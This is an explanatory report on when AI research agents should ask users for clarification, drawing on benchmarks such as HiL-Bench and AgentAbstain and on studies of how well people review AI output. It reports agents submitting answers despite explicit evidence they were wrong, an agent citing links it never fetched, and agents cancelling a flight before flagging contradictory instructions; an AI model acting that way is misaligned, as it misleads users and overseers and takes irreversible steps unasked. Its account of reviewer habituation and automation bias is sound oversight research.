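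In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative asked questions until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold, which developers had to choose separately for each task and each penalty for asking. The new method adjusted automatically, for example when a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal. It needs a usable estimate of the stakes, but a research agent's user may never have mentioned them.

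### Before, during or after the search

An agent can ask before it searches, when it presents a plan, during the run or in the finished report.

| Moment | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before searching | The purpose of the question and the meaning of its terms | The agent doesn't yet know which ambiguities matter |
| At plan approval | Scope and choice of sources | The user may not notice what the plan leaves out |
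| During the run | Conflicts and obstacles that only the search reveals | The run may have to wait for a reply |
| In the report | Choices that the agent can leave open | Any further research needs another run |

Commercial products concentrate on the first two. OpenAI says ChatGPT proposes a plan and may also ask clarifying questions. In an example from AI Engineer, which organises conferences for software developers, a user asks the Gemini app about recent advances in small nuclear reactors and companies in their supply chain. Gemini shows a plan on a card and waits for the user to edit it or start the research. Programmers who ask Google's agent for a plan can revise it over several rounds before approving it.

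Once the run has begun, OpenAI's design relies on the user to interrupt. That works if the user is watching and spots the problem, but the agent usually finds conflicts between sources first. Google advises programmers to tell the agent to state in the final report that a figure is unavailable instead of estimating it. Users can also ask about a finished report without repeating the research.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared these moments most directly in *IDRBench*. They shortened 100 detailed research requests and let agents ask about what was missing. A language model played the user and could see a reference report written for the original request. The team scored each agent's report on how closely it matched the reference report. On 30 of the tasks, they varied when two agents could ask questions.

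| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing the report | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions for both agents, although it allowed only one round and the research stage allowed three. Across 100 tasks and seven models, being able to ask raised the average score by 6.4 points, but it lowered the score in 19.9% of cases. The scores measure how well a report matches one user's wishes, not whether it is accurate. They may also overstate the benefit of asking, because the simulated user who answered the questions knew the target report. When two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, its score rose by 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 with the simulated user.

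The quality of an assistant's early questions may matter more than how many it asks. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that when Alibaba's Qwen DeepResearch asked better opening questions, its reports tended to be better. This is only a correlation, and some topics may make it easier both to ask good questions and to write good reports.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as an agent works. They removed a detail from the instructions for tool-use, office and programming tasks, then supplied it at a fixed point in the run without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows how often agents completed the tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts.

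| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal affects nearly every step, so correcting it late leaves little work worth keeping. Gulati and colleagues express this as

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

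where C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing detail. Input data, such as which file to use, affects fewer steps, and agents can sometimes find it themselves.

They conclude that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results don't support this as a general rule. On the programming tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through the run succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. On the office tasks, when the goal was missing, the timing of the clarification made no clear difference. Late clarification may also do less harm in research than in tool use, because an agent that misunderstood which cost the user wanted can still use many of the pages it has read.

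A late answer from the user helps only if the agent acts on it. *SteerSearch* (2026) found that search agents trained on fixed questions can stick to the original question after the user redirects them, even when they retrieve evidence for the new one. The paper's remedy is to introduce such changes at random points in training runs. The software around the agent can also help. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) aims to let users pause a run and redirect it without starting again.

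### What a useful handover contains

When Shaikh's agent hands a task to a stronger model, it passes on its partial reasoning, intermediate results, tool calls and retrieved evidence. A model can read all of this in seconds, but a person needs a shorter version with links to the rest. Every extra page adds to c, the cost of asking. A useful handover to a person contains:

- the user's question in its original wording, and the part that the agent can't settle
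- one or two specific questions, with the possible answers listed and room for another
- the evidence for each answer, with its date, its root source and any interest that the source has in the matter
- where the agent has searched, and which records it couldn't open
- the answer it currently favours, and how sure it is
- what each reply would change in the report
- what the agent will do if nobody replies, and when

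Feng and colleagues also limit their agents to one or two focused questions at a time. Dong and colleagues use yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, mainly because the agent has to calculate the value of every possible reply. Such questions are quick to answer, but a list of options can leave out the right one. The user asking about the pool might want to know what the council paid after grants, rather than the contract or the total.

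For the dispute over subsidence at Aldermere Baths, a handover to the council's engineering office might read:

> A resident has asked how far Aldermere Baths has sunk since it opened. Your surveyor measured 12 mm at the shallow end, and an engineer hired by a residents' group measured 31 mm in the same month. Both reports are attached. The surveyor's marker stands on the same made ground as the pool and may have sunk with it, so 31 mm seems more likely (about 70%). The planning register and council minutes don't mention any check of the marker. Has anyone checked whether the marker has moved (yes, no or not known)? If a check shows that it hasn't, the report will favour 12 mm. If there is no reply by 3 p.m. tomorrow, the report will give both figures and explain the doubt about the marker.

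## Do current agents ask for help at the right moments?

An agent can ask the council's engineers about the surveyor's marker only if it has noticed that nobody checked the marker. In tests published in the first half of 2026, agents usually missed gaps like this or filled them with a guess. The newest models do much better on one of these tests, which covers coding and database work. The evidence on research questions comes from older models and is less encouraging.

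### Gaps planted in coding tasks

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when information is missing from tasks they could otherwise do. In half of its 300 tasks the agent changes the code of a large program, and in the other half it writes a database query. Specialists planted 1,131 gaps, three to five in each task. Missing facts make up 42% of the gaps, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictions 22%. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

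The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions and is instructed to do so when it can't find something out for itself. A language model compares each question with a list of the gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information; otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". Most gaps become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of them when it could ask questions and explore the database, but 11% when it could ask questions but not explore.

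The team kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking questions, and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the information. Failures are therefore more likely to come from asking poorly than from coding poorly.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the team scores both precision (the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps it resolves). Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

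Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asked a single relevant question would have 100% precision and 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

The table shows the results for four models. "Solved" means that the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

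| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding** | | | | | |
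| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks is so steep partly because an agent that misses even one gap fails the task. A database task has about four gaps. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in only 14% of single attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. The 36% figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual 39%.

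This is also a reason not to apply the figures directly to research. A report that misses one ambiguity can still be useful, whereas a query with the wrong definition of a quick pit stop gives a wrong count. The team also made sure the agent could not find the missing information in its files. A research agent can often settle its doubts with another search, so it has to choose between searching and asking. HiL-Bench tests that choice only in part.

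### Newer models on the same test

Scale AI, the company behind the test, keeps a public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. By early December 2026, its top scores were about twice those of the best models in the original table. The scores appear to be shares of tasks solved, because the weakest models' scores match those in the paper.

| Model | Leaderboard, December 2026 | Original paper |
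|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 79.7% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | 9% |

Some older models score 11 to 15 points higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, so the test's set-up has probably changed, which may explain part of the progress. But Claude Fable 5.2 solves twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. Since guessing almost never works, a model that solves over three quarters of the tasks must be finding all the gaps in most of them. The older conclusion that no leading model asks at the right moments no longer holds for this kind of work.

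The leaderboard gives one score per model, which doesn't show how many needless questions the new models ask. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. Newer models don't always score higher, either. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scores 32.3%, below the older GPT-5.5.

### Questions that search can't settle

Search agents may fail to ask for help because they can always run another search instead. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions in English and Chinese that each describe something obscure, using only features it shares with something famous. One describes a team sport in which players take turns to hit a fast projectile while opponents try to stop it in the air. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport, but the description also fits baseball. The agent can ask yes-or-no questions, and a simulated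 user answers them from a list of hidden facts, such as the projectile being a plastic puck.

GPT-5 did best of the 17 models but got only 13.7% of answers right. It got 67.9% right when it had the hidden facts from the start. It also did better when it could ask questions but not search (25.2%) than when it could do both. Searching may have used up turns that would have been better spent on questions.

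The team then forced the models to ask more questions. On a sample of 50 test questions, GPT-5 got 20% right when it was allowed up to 20 turns, though it asked only about two questions of its own each time. When it had to ask at least eight, it got 40% right. Claude Sonnet 4 never scored above 18%, and GPT-4o mini did not improve. Commercial products did no better than the plain search agents. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Deep Research got 6.7% right.

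The test penalizes guessing heavily because the famous answer is always wrong. In ordinary use, most people who describe a game like this probably mean baseball, so an agent that assumes so would be right more often. The results are also limited to models from 2025 or earlier.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on ambiguities that arise in the middle of a search. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 ambiguous steps. At some, several people or things fit the description; at others, the question leaves out the date or the standard for a ranking. In other cases the question contains a factual error. The researchers ran the agents once with ordinary instructions and once with a reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask about it.

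| Model | Right answers, ordinary → reminded | Questions asked per task, ordinary → reminded |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% → 50.2% | 0.84 → 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% → 53.1% | 0.81 → 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% → 38.9% | 0.58 → 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% → 38.9% | 0.64 → 1.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% → 14.6% | 0.07 → 0.42 |

Each task has 2.2 ambiguous steps on average, so even the agents that were reminded asked too few questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 81.0% right on unambiguous versions of the tasks.

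At the ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked the user got past the step 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed straight away succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that searched at length before guessing, 51.9%. The comparison is biased towards asking because the simulated user always had the necessary clue. Long searches may also have happened at the harder steps. But Tao and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates. These are evidence that the step is ambiguous, but the agent doesn't treat them as a reason to ask.

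Agents were often better at spotting a factual error than at choosing between several plausible readings, because search results contradict an error. For the journalist in Veldmoor, an agent would therefore catch the council vote that never took place more easily than the ambiguity of "cost". A search for the pool's cost returns good pages for either meaning, so the agent can't tell from them that it has picked the wrong one.

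### Vague research requests

The closest evidence on whole research reports comes from Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They collected two weeks of requests that three junior researchers sent to DR Tulu. In 176 cases, a researcher read the answer and then rewrote the request to add missing information. Of the original requests in these cases, 45% lacked limits such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

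The team then removed the same kinds of information from nearly 900 test questions, for example by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". They gave both versions of each question to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and marked every report against the complete question.

Most often, the agents answered the vague version of the question with no sign that they had noticed anything missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports covered less of what the user wanted than reports on the full question did, especially when the vague version left out limits or technical terms. But the cited pages supported the claims just as often.

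The agents probably filled the gaps with what the model had learned in training. Fewer of the words in their search queries came from the user's question, and more appeared nowhere in the question, the earlier queries or the retrieved pages.

Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. For three of the four kinds of vague question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that didn't notice anything missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice the more serious gaps, which would explain the difference even if stating assumptions does no harm. A stated assumption also lets the user see what went wrong, a benefit their quality score doesn't measure.

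These agents had no tool for asking questions, so they could ask only by ending the run with a question instead of a report. They may therefore have asked less than they would in a product with a clarification step. The study left out commercial research products because the analysis required access to each agent's searches.

### Missing a gap, ignoring it or asking too much

An agent that asks at the wrong moments may have one of three quite different faults, and each calls for its own remedy.

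| Fault | Example from the tests | How it might look in Veldmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing the gap | GPT-5.4 found 23% of the gaps in database tasks | The agent takes "cost" to mean the building contract |
| Noticing it and proceeding | Claude Opus 4.6 submitted database answers despite clear evidence that they were wrong | The agent notes that the marker may have sunk, then reports one figure as fact |
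| Asking too much | Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, about a third of them relevant | The agent asks the resident five things, including which font to use |

A reminder helps agents notice gaps they would otherwise miss. In Tao and colleagues' test, it raised the average score for detecting ambiguity from 45% to 65%, but the share of right answers rose only from 29% to 34%.

The HiL-Bench traces give the clearest evidence that agents sometimes notice a problem and proceed anyway. An automatic classifier examined the runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up in a database task. In 8 of 20 such failures, the agent had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong but still submitted it, although it could have asked for help. This resembles the behaviour of the agents that called their search results useless and then searched again. A reminder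 to look for gaps won't fix this, but it may help if the surrounding software requires the agent to ask a question or state its doubt openly whenever it has recorded an unresolved conflict.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness with 263 pairs of almost identical tasks. One task in each pair contains a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores on a pair only if it holds back on that task and acts on the other. Always acting or always refusing therefore scores zero, and deciding at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

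Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 17 models, got just over 59% of the pairs right. On average, models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have done. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of eight kinds of problem. Models got an average of 28% of those pairs right, and the best score was 40%. In one such task, the user asks for a briefing on a policy document from 2024, the year given in the file's own record, but the official register gives 2025. The answers to many research questions depend on how conflicts like this are resolved.

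In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had appeared in a tool result. Some of these agents may have read the result and missed the problem, so the figure includes both failures to recognise the problem and failures to act on it. Either way, the agent had looked far enough in most of the failures.

In a few runs, the agent noticed a problem too late. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A research agent that makes this mistake does less harm because searching changes nothing, but it may still spend 20 minutes on a report before mentioning that the request was unclear.

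Agents that ask often don't always ask useful questions. In InteractComp, GPT-4o mini used 74% of its turns to ask questions but got only 7% of the answers right. On a sample of 50 problems, 22% of its 269 questions were useful, compared with 38% of GPT-5's 113. In one run on the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions, all about features that the sport shares with hockey, and then answered "Ice Hockey". By contrast, Qwen3.6-Max hardly ever asked in Tao and colleagues' test, but 95% of the questions it did ask were on target.

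### How sure models are before they act

An agent that recognises it is unsure must still decide whether to ask for help. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do compared with the inconvenience of asking, but models appear to have thresholds of their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these thresholds in eight models, using five collections of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a person would prefer. The fifth collection, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served only as an extra check.

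Each case came with a hint about how reliable a prediction would be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. By comparing each model's choices across hints of different strength, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which it handed over half its cases.

GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, so it acted even when its chance of being right was little better than even. The smaller GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%. Two other models had thresholds above 100%, which come from extending a straight line through the results and mean that the models tended to hand over cases even when the hint was very strong. Nobody had told the models how bad an error or a question would be for the user, but by the threshold formula, 53% suits a user for whom an error is about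 twice as bad as a question, and 91% suits one for whom it is 11 times as bad.

The researchers then removed the hints and inferred how accurate each model assumed it was from how often it handed over. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), the model acted as if it were more accurate than it was. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy was close to its real accuracy on average (80% against 78%), but in single conditions the assumed figure was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high. The method relies on the assumption that a model acts on its own uncertainty in the same way as on a stated percentage.

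The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer would be four times as bad as asking, so a model should act only if it is more than 75% confident. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and asking.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
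| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both a statement of the costs and time to reason about them. This suggests that the user of a research agent should say how much a mistake would matter, and that the agent should reason explicitly about that before deciding. However, all eight models are modest in size or fairly old by now, and predicting a yes or no from a short description is far simpler than judging a half-finished search.

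### Training agents to ask

Training can improve on prompting, though the most impressive result depends on unusual help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to read the accuracy from the hint and then compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, even on the film data, which it hadn't trained on.

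However, the hint gives the model its probability of being right, which is the hardest part of the decision, and leaves only arithmetic. Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%.

Even the 84% overstates the model's ability. The test used error costs of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which put the threshold for acting at 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A model that always puts its accuracy at 80% will act when the cost is 2 and ask when it is 8 or more, and those choices are often right whatever its true accuracy is. The accuracy estimate matters most when the cost is 4, where the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. A research agent gets no hint about its chance of being right on a particular question, so the results without the hint are the better guide.

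Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on HiL-Bench to train Qwen3-32B to find gaps. The model gained 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new database tasks and 30 new coding tasks, its questions were more relevant, and it found more gaps and solved more tasks than before training. Training on only one type of task also improved its questions on the other, but by a smaller amount.

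The transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps. But both types of task used the same tool, simulated colleague and method of planting gaps, so transferring to research would be a much bigger step.

The reward also favours asking. In a task with four gaps, a question that resolves a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. If p is the chance that a question is relevant, it pays to ask when

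0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 15%. That makes sense when every task has at least three gaps. Many research requests have none, and an agent trained this way might pester users who had asked a perfectly clear question. Mixing in complete requests, as AgentAbstain does with its pairs, would teach the agent when to leave the user alone.

### How often deployed agents ask

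The best public figures on agents in real use also come from coding. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it, and the difference grew with complexity.

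The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases, to get missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. These categories come from Claude's own reading of the sessions.

The pattern is encouraging, since harder tasks should raise more questions. But Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. In 32% of the interruptions, the user stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these involved simple mistakes, but in others the agent probably should have asked.

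A research agent may well show a different pattern. Programmers often watch Claude Code work, and its typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a question causes little delay and the user can quickly correct a wrong guess. A research run can last 20 minutes with nobody watching, so a needless question may hold up the work until the user returns, and a wrong assumption can shape the whole report before anyone can object.

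## Does human review catch the mistakes?

Somebody has to judge what the agent has found, whether a run ends in a finished report or a question to a person. In usage logs and most experiments from 2025 and 2026, people rarely opened the sources. When researchers planted errors, people caught about 40% to 80% of them, depending on what the software showed them.

### Do readers open the sources?

Most people say they check AI output for mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed Americans in May 2025 (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they did so at least sometimes.

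Browsing records give much lower figures, though they measure something narrower. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 US adults for a month. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people opened one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and the count covered only the first three sources.

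Researchers reading a literature report have more reason to check. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed the logs of Asta, Ai2's assistant for scientific literature. Only about 4% to 6% of its reports led to a click through to a paper. But clicking a citation first opens an excerpt from the paper, so some readers checked claims without leaving the report. Clicks to open these excerpts became 27% more common between a user's first query and their fourth.

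People asked to judge an answer's accuracy may not open its references. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students evaluated answers from nine chatbots. They clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%. Sometimes the agent hasn't opened the cited page either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 fetched at most 2.3% of the links it cited.

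### How many errors do people catch?

Opening a source helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, some of them wrong. When sources were available, 189 people never clicked one. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may click more, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The team also chose questions that people usually get wrong, which made the AI's errors unusually plausible.

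In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to reviewing a research report. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

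The paper reports accuracy (the share of judgements that were right) and acceptance (the share of answers that people marked as correct). With 30% of answers wrong, the share of errors caught is

(accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the group with AI explanations, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%.

| What the checker saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
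|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The AI explanations made people faster and more trusting, but those people missed more than half of the errors. Overall accuracy hardly differed because 70% of the answers were right, so someone could have scored that much by accepting every answer.

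Irons and colleagues told the model to write explanations justifying each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check it. Explanations from a real check might do less harm. The result is still relevant to research reports, which also contain arguments for their own conclusions. Short excerpts lost their advantage when an answer summarised or listed several points. Accuracy was then highest with the full article, although its lead over the three paragraphs was not statistically significant.

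### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Expertise reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82% to 46%.

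Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from its mistakes. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free suggestions. Part of that gap may come from good advice helping the second group, so it doesn't show how much worse the doctors reasoned with bad advice than they would have with none.

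The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's error when doing so took extra effort.

People can also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification, then received advice that sometimes contradicted it. In both groups, people discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

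These participants had already committed to an answer, which may explain much of the difference from the other experiments. The reader of a report starts from the agent's answer. If the order does matter, an engineer reviewing a report on Aldermere Baths should write down a rough estimate of how far the pool has sunk before reading the agent's figure. That would make automation bias less likely, but it would add some risk of the engineer rejecting a correct figure.

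### Do confidence scores and flagged conflicts help?

A confidence score should direct a reader's attention to the doubtful parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Some people saw no scores, while others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on uncertain words.

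None of the confidence displays made people more accurate. They were right 66% of the time without scores and 62% to 65% with them. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step cut the share of questions on which people opened a link from 56% to 32%, perhaps because people thought the steps had already been checked. The scores were realistic for current methods, which often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so more accurate scores might work better.

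In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions depended more on the AI's stated certainty than on whether its advice was correct.

Showing people that two assessments agree can mislead them, just as false corroboration misleads an agent. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and the other on specifications. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement didn't change people's decisions.

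Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI's wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. In one such explanation, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of the continent's 430 million, which is about half. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

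Readers can see from the contradiction about Brazil why the answer must be wrong, but they can't tell from two conflicting car valuations which one to believe. A report on the pool should therefore explain why the surveyor's marker is in doubt, as well as giving both measurements. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues also suggest explaining the conflict, but they haven't tested that design.

### Why attention fades

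The stopping rule for searches also applies to a reviewer's checks, with L as the cost of an uncaught error and c as the cost of a check. If a claim is wrong with probability q and the reviewer catches an error with probability d, the check is worthwhile if

q × d × L > c

With q = 5%, d = 60% and a check that takes two minutes, an error must waste at least 67 minutes of somebody's time to justify the check. If only 1% of claims are wrong, it must waste more than five and a half hours. As agents improve, each check becomes less likely to find an error, and a reader who has checked 50 sound claims has some reason to be less careful. But the reader may also be less careful with the one claim a decision depends on, where L is far higher.

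People who see frequent alerts learn to dismiss them. If software flags 30 claims in every report and three are wrong, nine in ten alerts are false alarms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval can wear down people's scrutiny until they review by reflex.

There is some evidence that programmers check AI-written code less carefully as they get used to reviewing it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. Better code could explain a rise in approvals, but an analysis of the reviewers' comments pointed more towards habituation. Reviewers of research reports may behave differently.

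Even alert reviewers can miss mistakes if they make the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. Similarly, a reviewer who checks that every link in a report works won't discover from this that £11.2 million covers only the pool's building contract.

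### The arithmetic of a review

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each claim in a 100-claim report needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to check them all. If five of the claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of errors, they find three on average and miss two, so 98% of the claims are right after correction.

The table compares this with two ways of checking only 20 claims. The flagged claims are the ones that a program considers doubtful.

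| What the reviewer checks | Time | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 claims | 200 minutes | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 claims at random | 40 minutes | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 20 flagged claims, including 4 of the errors | 40 minutes | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 flagged claims, including 2 of the errors | 40 minutes | 1.2 | 3.8 |

When the flags are good, checking only the flagged work gives most of the benefit of a full check in a fifth of the time. But flags based on the agent's own confidence will miss the errors the agent is sure about. Two systems with almost the same accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a pair whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

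Checking a random sample of claims is a poor way to correct a single report. The reviewer has a 52% chance of finding no error in the sample, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the rest is sound. Random samples are more useful across many reports, where they show how often the agent is wrong and whether the flags miss errors. For a single report, the reviewer should start with the claims the decision depends on, then check the flagged ones.

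The reviewer also raises false alarms. If they reject 9% of correct claims, as people with the full article did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a full check produces eight or nine false alarms along with the three real errors. Somebody then has to separate these from the real errors, or the review will introduce new mistakes.

A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic for difficult work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of eight planted weaknesses. At that rate, a full check of the report would find only one or two of its five errors. A second reviewer would help most if the two reviewers tended to miss different errors.

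AI reviewers can provide a second check. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 errors, and together they caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would probably also accumulate with more systems.

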